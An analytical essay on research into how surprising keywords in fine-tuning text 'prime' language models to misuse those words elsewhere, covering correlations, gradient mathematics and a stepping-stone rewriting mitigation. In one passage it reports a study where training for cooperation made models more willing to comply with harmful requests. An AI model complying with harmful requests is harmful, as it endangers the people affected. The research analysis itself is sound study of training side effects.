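A word can be improbable whether entropy is high or low. One of the boring stories in Outlandish ends with "I heard someone say the artist was from Tajikistan." Many countries could complete that sentence, so entropy is high and no single country is very probable. In the text about a vermilion banana, if a model assigns most of the probability to "yellow", entropy is low, but "vermilion" is still improbable. The Tajikistan sentence is believable, so a low keyword probability doesn't mean that a text is false or strange.

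The team calculated the Pearson correlation between each of the eight measurements and the logarithm of the priming score. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the points follow a straight line. Keyword probability had the highest average correlation. The paper charts the coefficients but gives no values in its text, so it is easier to see how the predictors rank than how strong the best one is.

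The loss on the whole text predicted the spillover less well than the surprise of the keyword did. The two measures can differ because a text can be easy to predict except for one word. The result suggests that the surprise of the keyword itself matters more than the difficulty of the text around it.

The researchers got very similar results when they repeated the comparison with the Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the values. A few extreme scores can dominate a Pearson correlation, but they have less effect on ranks. Both methods test one measurement at a time. The paper does not report a regression on several measurements together, which would show whether entropy or length helps predict the spillover once the keyword's probability is known.

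### The threshold near 0.001

When the team plotted keyword probability against priming, they noticed a change at a probability of about 0.001, or about 10 bits of surprise. Texts with a keyword probability below this threshold caused priming, while those above it caused very little. Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can apply the threshold with one pass through the text and no training.

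The researchers found the threshold only by inspecting their results, and they don't report how many texts it misclassifies. It would also flag much harmless and useful material. A model that guessed evenly among 200 countries would give each a probability of 0.005, and a country that writers seldom mention could easily fall below 0.001, as could the name of a newly appointed minister or the date of a recent event. People usually train a model on new facts because it can't yet predict them, so the threshold may be more useful for deciding which texts to check first than which to reject.

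The pattern appeared in both sizes of PaLM 2 and in FLAN, Gemma-2b and Llama-7b. In PaLM 2, it appeared with both kinds of training, Alpaca fine-tuning and continued pretraining on Wikipedia. These models come from two companies and differ in their training data and design, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But every replication used the same 12 keywords and the same texts, nearly all of them written by Gemini. If the pattern depended on something peculiar to those texts, it would show up in every model. New keywords and texts by human writers would be a harder test, as would larger and more recent models.

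### Rare words and the arithmetic of ratios

Part of the correlation could come from how the priming score is calculated. The score divides by the keyword's starting probability on the test prompts. A rare word such as "vermilion" has a low probability in almost any context, so it tends to have both a low probability in the injected text and a low starting probability on the test prompts.

Suppose training raises the probability of both "vermilion" and "purple" to 0.001 on some prompt. If "vermilion" started at 0.000001 and "purple" at 0.0001, their scores are 1,000 and 10. A user would now see the two words equally often on that prompt, yet "vermilion" appears to have primed 100 times as strongly. With enough such pairs, low keyword probability would correlate with high scores even if surprise in the injected text had no effect.

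Research on metaphor is a reason for caution, because a word's surprise and its rarity can overlap closely. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compared the two as predictors of how novel a metaphor is. For Pythia-70M, a small open model, the rank correlation between surprise and novelty peaked at 0.62 early in pretraining and had fallen to 0.45 after 17 billion tokens. A simple measure of the word's rarity in the model's training data correlated with novelty at about 0.63 almost throughout.

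This problem disappears when comparing texts for a single keyword, because all 110 share the same starting probabilities on the test prompts. The word's overall rarity is also constant, so it can't explain why one text about vermilion causes more spillover than another.

The separate plots for the 12 keywords are therefore more reliable, and the team reports that the threshold held across them. The paper is not entirely clear about whether the team calculated the main coefficients within each keyword or over all 1,320 texts together, since it describes a correlation over the whole dataset but also refers to an "average correlation".

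Even among texts that share a keyword, something other than surprise could cause the priming, because texts in which the keyword is surprising also tend to be fantastical or false. Comparing texts within a category would help, but each category has only ten texts per keyword. The strongest evidence that surprise itself matters comes from a separate experiment, in which the team reworded texts to make the keyword less surprising and priming fell.

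### What the correlation means for a single text

A correlation can be strong across a large collection of texts and still predict individual texts poorly. The table shows what three possible correlation strengths would imply if both quantities followed a joint bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. I calculated these values under that assumption; they are not results from the DeepMind experiments.

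| Strength of correlation | Share of variation explained | Typical error, compared with having no predictor | Pairs of texts ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 87% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 71% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 44% | 86% |

For a correlation of strength $r$, the second column is $r^2$, the third is $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ and the fourth is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. The fourth column is the chance that, of two texts picked at random, the one with the less probable keyword causes more priming, compared with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

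The correlation uses the logarithm of the score, so a prediction error multiplies or divides the score itself. If scores typically vary by a factor of ten and the correlation is 0.7, a typical error is a factor of about five. Among texts with a predicted score of 20, about two thirds would score between 4 and 100. Keyword probability could still be very useful for sorting thousands of texts by risk, but to find out what one particular text will do, a developer would have to train a model on it and measure the result.

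The correlation would probably also be weaker on a more uniform set of texts, because the wide range of texts in Outlandish makes a trend easy to see. If a company trained a model on a year's worth of product announcements, the texts would be much more alike, so the trend would explain less of the difference in spillover between them.

### Contradictory, ordinary and scrambled texts

In the 2024 study of five facts, Sun and colleagues found that the contradictory facts caused significantly more priming than either the ordinary versions or the scrambled ones, which had their words in random order. Almost every word in a scrambled text is hard to predict, so surprise alone doesn't determine how much priming a text causes. The model also remembered the contradictory facts for longer, and the team described a "sweet spot" between complete agreement with common knowledge and complete randomness.

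In the ordinary version of the claim about mammals from Uranus, mammals arose on Earth "earlier than 79 million years ago". The scrambled version includes the words "years ago came 79 toilet killed epistemic dinosaurs". The published comparison of priming uses only the three test prompts on speed, distance and DNA, a very small sample compared with the 1,320 texts in the later dataset.

The ordinary version should cause less priming if its keywords are less surprising, so this half of the result looks consistent with the 2025 finding. But "79" comes just before "million years ago" in both the contradictory and the ordinary text, and a model may find that exact number about equally hard to guess in each. If so, something other than how surprising "79" was caused the difference. The ordinary texts also vary in how ordinary they are, and one refers to "the health of the marine multiverse".

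The scrambled version is harder to explain, because "79" should be very surprising between "came" and "toilet". The reason may be that the keyword has no sensible role there. The test prompts about speed and distance call for a number, which is how the contradictory text uses "79". In the scrambled text it is just one word in a list, so the model could learn to reproduce it without becoming more likely to give it as a measurement. If so, a keyword spreads when it is both surprising and used in the way the test prompt requires. Neither DeepMind study tested this directly.

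The 2025 dataset includes 120 scrambled texts. Sun and colleagues chart the average log priming score of every category and mark those that differ significantly from at least one other, but they draw no conclusion in the text about the scrambled category. The overall correlation can't show whether scrambled texts follow the trend, because they make up only one eleventh of the data. Even if they all caused less priming than their keyword probabilities predict, the trend across the other ten categories would still be strong.

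The dataset would allow a direct test, because the scrambled texts are shuffled fantastical ones and so share their vocabulary. If scrambled texts cause less priming than fantastical texts with the same keyword and a similar keyword probability, then surprise has its full effect only in a coherent text. If they cause about the same amount, the 2024 result may have come from its small sample.

### Surprise and sentence structure

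Researchers had already linked surprise to priming in work on sentence structure. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) tested eight models on pairs of sentences about giving. The first sentence had the structure of either "The girl gave the ball to the boy" or "The girl gave the boy the ball". They measured how much more probable the second sentence was when its structure matched the first than when it didn't.

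More surprising first sentences had a larger priming effect. In a statistical analysis of 30,000 items for each structure, a one-standard-deviation increase in the first sentence's surprise was associated with a rise of 0.39 in the priming measure for one structure and 0.42 for the other. Psychologists have found the same tendency in people, and one theory explains it as learning from error, with larger prediction errors leading to larger adjustments.

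Surprise was far from the strongest predictor. Repeating the verb had a coefficient of about 1.5 for both structures, and repeating small words such as "the" was also a strong predictor. Together, the factors explained only 26 percent of the variation for one structure and 23 percent for the other. The appendix reports that neither statistical fit converged, so the exact coefficients are uncertain.

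These results support the vermilion finding only indirectly, because they concern text in the prompt, where Sun's team found a much weaker link between keyword probability and priming. The finding that repeated words matter is still relevant, because the hurricane text shares the phrase "the color" with its test prompts.

### Metaphors that a model did not take up

A more recent experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether a single training example could change the metaphors a model writes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught it the format. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each of five topics to see which images the model preferred for each, such as "river" for time.

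Next, they repeated the training with one extra metaphor per topic. When the extra metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of the samples. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1 to 12 percent. Finally, they used implausible food images, such as "Time is a sandwich", and the model adopted none of them. After the sandwich example, "river" was still the most common image for time, at 48 percent. The model adopted the implausible image for time only when the training set contained five to seven copies of it.

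The most surprising images therefore had the least effect, the opposite of the pattern for keywords in Outlandish. This may be partly because the two studies measure different kinds of change. If the probability of "sandwich" rose from 0.000001 to 0.001, the ratio would be 1,000, but 100 samples would still contain no sandwiches about 90 percent of the time. If "river" rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the ratio would be only 2, but it would appear about 40 more times in 100 samples. The sampling method also left out the least probable words at each step, which could exclude a word with a probability of several percent, although Fortier and colleagues found similar patterns with more permissive settings.

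Pucci and colleagues tested how a matching example in the prompt affected two sentence structures. The rarer structure increased more relative to its starting level, while the more common one had the larger absolute increase. Which structure the example affected more therefore depends on whether the change is measured in relative or absolute terms.

The difference between relative and absolute change can't explain the whole disagreement, because the DeepMind keywords also appeared in sampled text and replaced answers that had been highly probable. The amount of training also differed. Fortier and colleagues' single metaphor was one of 985 examples, and the model saw it at most 15 times. An Outlandish text took one of the eight places in each minibatch, for 20 or more minibatches. But the DeepMind team saw their pattern after as few as three presentations, so the amount of training may not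 fully explain the disagreement either.

The two studies also differ in what they compare. Fortier and colleagues compared different words in the same context, such as "river" and "sandwich" after "Time is a". The best evidence from Outlandish comes from comparing the same word in different contexts, where a larger ratio on a test prompt always means a larger absolute rise.

The metaphor experiment also tested the model on the same instruction it had been trained on, so it measured whether the model learned the new example, not whether the example affected its responses to other instructions. To measure spillover, researchers could train a model on the sandwich metaphor, ask it for a metaphor about memory, and check whether "sandwich" had become more probable. Without that test, the experiment is a reason to doubt that surprising text is always learned easily, but it isn't direct evidence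 against the link between surprise and priming.

### Forecasting changes in behaviour

Other researchers have tried to predict spillover in a model's general behaviour rather than in a single word. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 tendencies, including cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness. They trained three models on 50 examples of one tendency at a time and measured how the other tendencies changed. Some effects were unwelcome. For instance, training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

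The best predictor of these changes was the result of the same training on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The results of instructing a model to show the tendency, without training it, had a correlation of 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, reached only about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues concluded that no single predictor dominates. People may be worse than models at such forecasts. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues collected 6,575 ordinary-looking training sets with unexpected effects on behaviour in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), and found that leading models predicted the effects better than people did.

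Priming by a single keyword may be easier to forecast because it concerns one word and a narrow set of prompts. But predictions from other models have succeeded, and Sun's team could test that approach on priming. They have priming scores for the same 1,320 texts in several models, so they could check whether a text's score in Gemma predicts its score in Llama better than keyword probability does. If it does, a trial run on a small model would give a better warning than the surprise of the word.

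## Why would a more surprising word spread further?

The mechanism is unknown. Sun and colleagues proposed and tested one explanation, but they write that "despite our efforts, the mechanism still eludes us". The mathematics of training predicts that a surprising keyword should spread further, though not for the most obvious reason. The DeepMind data only partly fit this prediction.

### The push in a single step

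A more surprising word may spread further because a larger error causes a larger correction, as in the error-based theory of how people pick up sentence structures. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) notes that the rival theory, in which a recent structure stays active in memory, doesn't predict a stronger effect from surprising examples.

Language models also learn from prediction errors, but the error that drives each training step has a ceiling. To see this, we need the scores that a model computes before it produces probabilities. Every token $w$ in the vocabulary gets a score $z_w$, called a logit, and the model converts the logits after a context $C$ into probabilities:

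$$P(w \mid C) = \frac{e^{z_w(C)}}{\sum_v e^{z_v(C)}}$$

The loss at the keyword $k$ is $L = -\ln P(k \mid C)$. Differentiating it gives the direction in which training pushes each logit:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = 1 - P(k \mid C), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_w} = -P(w \mid C) \quad \text{for every other token } w$$

Training therefore pushes the keyword's logit up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. A keyword with a probability of 0.00001 gets a push of 0.99999, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.9. The first word is five times as surprising as the second (16.6 bits against 3.3), but its push is only 11 percent stronger, so a single step can't explain why it would spread much further.

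### The total distance

The two words differ much more in how far they have to go. If the other logits stay fixed, the change in the keyword's logit equals the change in its log odds:

$$\Delta z_k = \ln\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{1-P_{\text{after}}} - \ln\frac{P_{\text{before}}}{1-P_{\text{before}}}$$

A keyword's logit must rise by about 13.7 to take its probability from 0.00001 to 0.9, but by only 4.4 if the probability starts at 0.1. Training updates shrink as the word becomes more probable, so a less surprising word stops causing large changes sooner. Sun's team tested essentially this explanation, reasoning that memorizing a surprising text requires a greater change in probability and that priming might follow from the size of that change.

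*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis, shows this fading push in a small network trained on artificial data with three classes. When an example's label contradicted the labels of similar examples, the network's prediction for it at first moved towards their class. Once the network had learned the similar examples, their push became weak. The contradictory example was still unlearned, so its own push was now stronger and turned the prediction towards its label. This system is much simpler than a language model, but the formula for the push is the same.

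### How a change reaches another context

A larger change in the hurricane text matters for sand only if some of it carries over. Let $T$ be a test prompt such as "The color of sand typically is". A small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, changes the keyword's logit after that prompt by approximately

$$\Delta z_k(T) \approx \nabla_\theta z_k(T) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

Here $\nabla_\theta z_k(T)$ is the gradient of the logit, not of the loss. For now, suppose that the step comes only from the push on the keyword in the injected text. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, it is then

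$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, [1 - P(k \mid C)] \, \nabla_\theta z_k(C)$$

Substituting this into the previous line gives

$$\Delta z_k(T) \approx \eta \, [1 - P(k \mid C)] \; \nabla_\theta z_k(T) \cdot \nabla_\theta z_k(C)$$

The last part is the overlap of the two gradients. It is large and positive when the weights that would raise "vermilion" after the hurricane text would also raise it after the sand prompt. It is near zero when different weights matter in the two contexts, and it can be negative. The logit in the injected text itself changes according to the same formula with $C$ in place of $T$, so we can divide one by the other to find the share of the change that carries over:

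$$\rho = \frac{\nabla_\theta z_k(T) \cdot \nabla_\theta z_k(C)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta z_k(C) \rVert^2}$$

For example, in the model's last layer, the logit is usually the product $u_k \cdot h(C)$, where $u_k$ is the keyword's list of weights and $h(C)$ is the list of numbers the model computed from the context. The gradient with respect to $u_k$ is $h(C)$, so this layer's contribution to the overlap is $h(C) \cdot h(T)$. Two contexts that both call for a colour probably produce similar lists, and a prompt about countries probably produces a less similar one. This would fit the finding that priming is much weaker across themes.

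Suppose that 20 percent of the change carries over, a figure chosen only for illustration. The odds of the keyword after the test prompt are then multiplied by $e^{0.2 \, \Delta z_k(C)}$:

| Keyword probability before training | Push in the first step | Logit change needed to reach 0.9 | Odds after the test prompt multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
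| 0.001 | 0.999 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 11.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 13.7 | 15.5 |

If a word remains improbable after the test prompt, its odds and probability are almost equal, so the last column is close to the priming ratio for that prompt. The simple theory therefore correctly predicts that more surprising words spread further, with the most surprising word spreading about six times as much as the least surprising one.

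It doesn't predict a threshold, however. In the table, the effect grows by a factor of about 1.6 for every tenfold fall in keyword probability, with no change in that rate near 0.001, where Sun's team noticed one. The real trend may be smoother than it looks on their plots, or some other factor may affect very improbable words.

A carry-over of 20 percent is also too small to explain the most striking errors. If "vermilion" had a probability of 0.0001 after the sand prompt, raising it to 0.5 would take a logit change of about 9.2, which is two thirds of 13.7. Most of the change would have to carry over for the keyword to replace a confident answer like "gray".

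### Where the picture is rough

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but the DeepMind team used Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. Weights that have barely moved can take relatively large steps, so the spread depends on a reweighted version of the overlap. Adam also uses momentum, which carries part of each step into later ones. Ren's analysis also leaves out momentum, and the thesis lists it as future work.

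The overlap also changes as the weights change. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that the overlap stays nearly fixed only in sufficiently wide networks with suitable starting weights and small learning rates. Ren relies on a weaker assumption, that the ranking of how strongly examples affect one another stays fairly stable. In a network learning to recognize handwritten digits, the overlaps changed considerably in size during training but much less in ranking.

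The derivation also leaves out how training changes the probabilities of other tokens. In the text about a vermilion banana, training strongly pushes down the probability of "yellow" if the model had expected it. If "yellow" and "vermilion" depend on many of the same weights, this could make "vermilion" less likely in other contexts and cancel some of the priming. Each actual training step also includes gradients from the rest of the injected text and from the seven ordinary texts in the minibatch.

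Ren's full formula includes the pushes on all tokens. To first order, the change in the log probabilities after prompt $T$ is

$$\Delta \log P(\cdot \mid T) \approx -\eta \; \mathcal{A}(T) \, \mathcal{K}(T, C) \, \mathcal{G}(C)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction and the correct token, $\mathcal{K}$ contains the gradient overlaps for every pair of tokens, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Because of $\mathcal{A}$, a word becomes more probable only if its logit rises more than the average rise across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. If the hurricane text raised the logits of all colour words equally, "vermilion" would hardly become more probable relative to "gray".

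Answers with several tokens are harder to analyse because each token depends on the ones before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) avoids this by analysing only the first token of an answer, where the formula applies directly. The priming score is also computed at the first position after the prompt, so the formula suits it well.

### Memorization and priming over the first five steps

If the distance explanation is right, texts whose keyword rises more in probability within the injected text should also cause more priming. Sun's team plotted the change in log priming score against the change in log memorization score over the first five gradient steps. If the first change were the same fraction of the second for every text, the points would lie close to a straight line with that fraction as its slope.

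The two changes were coupled in PaLM 2 but not in Llama-7b or Gemma-2b. The correlation between memorization and priming in FLAN also differed significantly from that in PaLM 2. In all of these models, though, less probable keywords caused more priming. Sun and colleagues concluded that the models learn to prime in different ways.

The FLAN result rules out an explanation based on architecture alone, because FLAN shares PaLM 2's architecture. The gradient formula allows the two models to differ, since the overlap depends on the current values of the weights, and instruction training changed those values. So we can't work out the carry-over from a model's design, and would have to measure it in each trained model.

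The Llama and Gemma results are stronger evidence against the idea that surprising texts primed more only because the model had further to go in memorizing them. If that were the reason, priming and memorization should have risen together. One possible defence is that five steps are too few to test the idea. In the simple theory, all improbable keywords get almost the same push at first, so the difference in distance would not matter yet. If every keyword's logit responded equally to a push, by the time the logit of a keyword that started at a probability of 0.00001 had gained 5 units, one that started at 0.001 would have gained 4.9, and one that started at 0.1 would have gained 3. Differences between texts in the first five steps would then come mostly from other sources, such as the size of their gradients.

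This defence has its own problem, because Sun's team found the usual link between keyword probability and priming in PaLM 2 after only three presentations of a text. If a very improbable word gains its advantage over a fairly improbable one only late in learning, that advantage should not be visible so soon, unless the model had already nearly learned the less surprising words by then. Comparing the texts at the end of training, and reporting the final keyword probability for each, would test the distance explanation more directly.

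Surprising texts may also have a larger carry-over to other prompts, in addition to requiring a larger increase in the keyword's probability. When a context already makes the keyword likely, the model can build on features specific to that situation. An unexpected keyword has few such features, so training may rely more on general ones, such as a signal that a colour comes next, which would also be active after the sand prompt. Priming could then increase with surprise even where it doesn't follow the amount of memorization, as in Llama and Gemma. Researchers could test this hypothesis by calculating the gradient overlap for each text before training. Discarding the largest weight changes reduced priming but left memorization largely intact, which is some evidence that the two depend partly on different weights.

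### Similar inputs pull each other along

In Ren's digit experiment, one training step on an image of a "4" also made the network more likely to label an image of a "9" as a "4", but hardly changed its prediction for an image of a "0". This is a visual counterpart of priming, because the newly learned label carried over to an input that only resembled the training example. The effect grew with further training, then gradually vanished as the network learned the correct labels for all the digits.

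In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) extended this analysis to language models. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 pairs of prompts and preferred responses, and tracked the probabilities the models assigned to various other responses to 500 of the prompts. Rewordings of the preferred response became more probable at first and then less probable, while ungrammatical responses became less probable throughout.

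In the most relevant result, Ren and Sutherland paired a question with the answer to a different training question and found that the probability of that wrong answer kept rising during training, although more slowly than that of the right one. They attribute the rise to the resemblance between the two question-and-answer pairs and to training on the answer after its own question. They suggest that this could cause some hallucinations, where a model uses a phrase from one context in another, but they call the explanation hypothetical.

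The second force works the same way as the spread of "vermilion" from joy to sand. However, the model was trained on 5,000 examples, so we can't tell how much any one of them contributed. The experiment also didn't compare answers by their surprise. In Ren's formula, surprise affects a single step only through the gap $\mathcal{G}$, which has the same upper limit as before. The work therefore explains well why learning spreads to similar inputs, but adds little about why surprising words spread further.

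### Generalization and error from one process

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that useful inference and false association both come from out-of-context reasoning, in which a model connects separate pieces of training data to reach a conclusion that none of them contains. If a model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French, and then that Raul lives in Paris, it can infer that Raul speaks French. If it instead learns that the other people live in Paris and code in Java, it may infer that Raul codes in Java too.

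To test this, the researchers divided fictitious people into five groups, each with its own fact and implication. They trained five models, each with seven to nine billion weights, on everyone's facts but on the implications for only 20 percent of the people. Each model then ranked ten candidate answers for the remaining people, with 0 as the top rank. For real links between cities and languages, the correct answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. For invented links, such as those between professions and colours or sports and music, the averages ranged from 0.15 to 4.55.

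The invented links were therefore much less reliable. A model that knew which kind of answer was needed, but guessed at random among the five answers of that kind, would have an average rank of 2. Of the 20 averages for invented links, ten were below 1 and three were above 2, so some models learned some of these associations well and others hardly at all. Whether the invented links count as hallucinations is also debatable. If every known resident of a place codes in Java, it is reasonable to guess that the next one does, even without a causal connection.

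Huang and colleagues explain the process with a transformer (the type of network behind these language models) reduced to a single layer. It learned to make the inference when two of its weight matrices, called the output and value matrices, were separate, but not when a single combined matrix replaced them. Their mathematical analysis attributes the difference to a preference built into gradient descent. With separate matrices, training favours solutions in which their product $W$ has a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values:

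$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W)$$

Each singular value measures how strongly the matrix acts along one of its independent directions. Minimizing the sum of these values tends to produce a matrix that uses few directions, so the network uses the same direction for a fact and its implication instead of storing them separately. This would make their gradients overlap.

Huang and colleagues cite the vermilion work among the findings their results echo. But their training data included several people for whom both the fact and the implication were true, which gave the models evidence for the association, whereas the hurricane text contains no example that connects joy with sand. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the inference depends only on the proportion of people for whom the training data include both statements, so surprise plays no role. The theory could help explain why spillover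 happens, and why wanted and unwanted forms are hard to separate, but it doesn't explain the link with keyword probability.

### Knowledge that is easy to read out

A more recent study suggests that the spread of new learning depends on how the model already represents the things involved. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) created new relations by replacing the answers of old ones with arbitrary labels. For example, in the relation between places and continents, they replaced "Europe" with "crab" and "Asia" with "zebra". They trained a model on the new labels for some places, without explaining the rule, and tested it on others. If the model builds on its knowledge that Paris and Munich are both in Europe, then after learning "crab" for Paris it should also answer "crab" for Munich.

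Before this training, the researchers measured how easily a classifier called a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's internal representation of each place. For each possible answer, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation (here reduced to 16 dimensions), and it chooses the answer with the highest sum. If the probe works well, the representation contains the information in a form that later computations can easily use.

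Mehri and Schütze tested 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Within each model, the accuracy of the probe correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well the new relation generalized to places outside the training set. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, the number of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects appeared in a large text collection. Recall alone predicted this generalization less well, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74. A model may therefore recall that Munich is in Europe and still fail to use this fact when it learns something new about Paris.

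When learning spread wrongly, it also tended to follow the structure that the probe had found. For each wrong animal a model gave, the researchers translated the label back into the original answer, so that "zebra" for Munich became "Asia". This answer was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers for 21.5 percent of the errors, compared with 8.8 percent when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. It was among the original model's top three for only 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling.

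These results fit the gradient account. If the representations of Paris and Munich share a direction for Europe, a gradient step that makes "crab" more likely after Paris will also make it more likely after Munich. Another direction could represent "a colour comes next", and through it, learning "vermilion" from the hurricane text might make the word more likely after the sand prompt. Researchers could test this by measuring how easily that information can be decoded from the model's representation after each prompt, then checking whether priming is stronger where decoding is easier.

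The study also suggests that surprise alone can't determine how far learning spreads. The new labels were arbitrary, so they should all have been improbable before training, yet some relations generalized far better than others. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories in one model hardly changed the ranking of the relations. But the researchers didn't manipulate readability directly, so something else about the relations could have caused both readability and generalization. They also trained on at least 25 subjects per relation and measured desired generalization, whereas the vermilion experiments used a single text and measured an error.

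## Does explaining the surprising word step by step reduce the spillover?

The correlation between surprise and priming can't show that surprise is the cause, so Sun and colleagues took texts that had caused a lot of priming, had them reworded to make the same keyword easier to predict, and trained the models again. If surprise causes priming, the new versions should cause less of it.

### How the rewriting works

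The team call their method a "stepping-stone" strategy because related words lead up to the surprising one. They prompted Gemini to rewrite each text less tersely while keeping the same content and facts. Gemini had to explain first, use a closely related word before the keyword, and include the keyword only once, at the end.

In the text about the friend's book, the original wording is "the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion". In Gemini's version, the banana "is predominantly a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion". Hardly anyone would guess "vermilion" after "a ripe banana is", but it is one of a few obvious guesses after "bright red-orange".

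The claim is still surprising, but the surprise now comes earlier. For an intermediate word $m$ followed by the keyword $k$, the two surprises add up:

$$\text{surprise}(m, k \mid C) = -\log_2 P(m \mid C) - \log_2 P(k \mid C, m)$$

As an invented example, suppose "vermilion" has a probability of 0.00001 in the original text, or 16.6 bits of surprise. In the rewrite, "red-orange" might have a probability of 0.0002 (12.3 bits), and "vermilion" a probability of 0.05 after it (4.3 bits). The total is still 16.6 bits, but only about a quarter of it now comes from the keyword. Real totals won't match exactly, since the rest of the wording changes too. Sun and colleagues similarly describe their aim as dividing the surprise between the keyword and the intermediate words.

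The method needs a related word that makes the keyword easier to guess, and many new facts don't have one. For example, no explanation makes it easy to guess the surname of a newly appointed minister or the "79" in the claim about mammals from Uranus.

A blog post by a member of the team, *What happens when LLMs learn new things*, compares the strategy to memory consolidation, in which the brain replays new experiences and gradually moves them into long-term storage. The comparison is loose, because consolidation spreads learning over time, while a stepping-stone text spreads the surprise over the words of a passage.

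### How far priming fell

The rewrites made the keywords much less surprising, and priming fell with them. The median reduction in the priming score was 75 percent in PaLM 2 and about 50 percent in Gemma-2b and Llama-7b. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 50 to 95 percent, but this also covers a second method, which discards part of the weight update.)

It is unclear how many texts these medians are based on. The body of the paper describes the four texts that caused the most priming for each of the 12 keywords, 48 in all. But the appendix lists these results among those that used only the first four keyword sets, which would leave 16 texts if the team took four from each. With 48 independent results, a 95 percent confidence interval for the median would span about the middle third of them. With 16, it would run from the fourth lowest to the fourth highest, so the true median could be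 well away from 75 percent. Texts that share a keyword also aren't fully independent, which widens the uncertainty further.

A 75 percent reduction is also small compared with the spread of scores, which can differ by orders of magnitude. A text that scored 1,000 would still score 250. If the scores for one keyword follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the four highest of 110 texts would average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Cutting their scores by 75 percent would lower that average by 0.6 standard deviations, leaving it above roughly nine in ten of the texts for that keyword.

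Whether a user would notice the reduction depends on how probable the keyword becomes after training on the original text. In the earlier invented example, training raised "vermilion" to 0.7 after the sand prompt, and "gray" fell from 0.6 to 0.18. If training on the rewritten text raised "vermilion" to only 0.175, a quarter of 0.7, "gray" would be the top answer again at about 0.5. If the original text had raised "vermilion" only to 0.001, the model would almost never write the word after training on either version.

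Sun and colleagues also report that the model still memorized the original text. Their discussion doesn't give the keyword's final probability, so we can't tell how reliably the model completed the sentence. It also doesn't make clear whether the rewrites replaced the original text in training or were added to it. If they replaced it, the model learned to complete a sentence it had never been trained on, which is a useful kind of transfer. Good recall is less informative if the original stayed in the training data.

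### Would the scores have fallen anyway?

The team chose the texts because they had caused the most priming. Extreme results are usually partly due to chance, so some of these scores would probably have fallen on a second run even without a rewrite, an effect called regression to the mean.

The size of this effect depends on how closely a text's first score predicts its second. The table shows the expected fall for the top four of 110 texts if rewriting had no effect. These figures are calculated rather than taken from the experiments, and they again assume a bell curve with a standard deviation of a factor of ten.

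| Correlation between first and second score | Expected fall with no real effect |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 77% |

If the team repeated a run with the same text and starting weights, the correlation would probably be very high. A rewritten text is a less exact repeat. Part of a high score may come from a quirk of phrasing that almost any rewrite would remove. Regression to the mean could therefore account for a substantial part of the fall, and we need to compare other rewrites of the same texts to find out how much.

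Sun's team made two such comparisons. In the first, Gemini reworded the text without changing its style or content, and the team then shuffled the sentences. Earlier research had found that rewording and reordering help models learn. In the second, Gemini wrote about what would follow if the claim were true. The team reasoned that a model might misuse "vermilion" because it hasn't learned the fact's logical consequences.

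Stepping-stone rewriting reduced priming more than either alternative did. If all three methods started from the same texts, regression to the mean should affect them about equally, so it can't explain the difference.

The size of that advantage matters more to the causal argument than the 75 percent reduction does. The paper charts the smaller reductions but doesn't give figures for them in the text. If plain rewording cut priming by 50 percent, the stepping stones roughly halved what remained. If it cut priming by only 10 percent, the stepping stones caused nearly all of the fall.

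Sun and colleagues also report this comparison only for PaLM 2 XS, not for Gemma or Llama, where the fall was smaller. By the calculation above, a correlation of about 0.86 between the two scores would be enough to produce a 50 percent fall with no real effect. The risk of such a fall is lower if the team chose the texts by their scores in PaLM 2, because a text that scored high by chance in one model won't necessarily do so in another.

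### What else the rewrites changed

The banana examples show how much the versions differ apart from the keyword's probability:

| Version | Length | Words just before "vermilion" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 words | "the primary color of a ripe banana is" |
| Stepping-stone | 32 words | "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as" |
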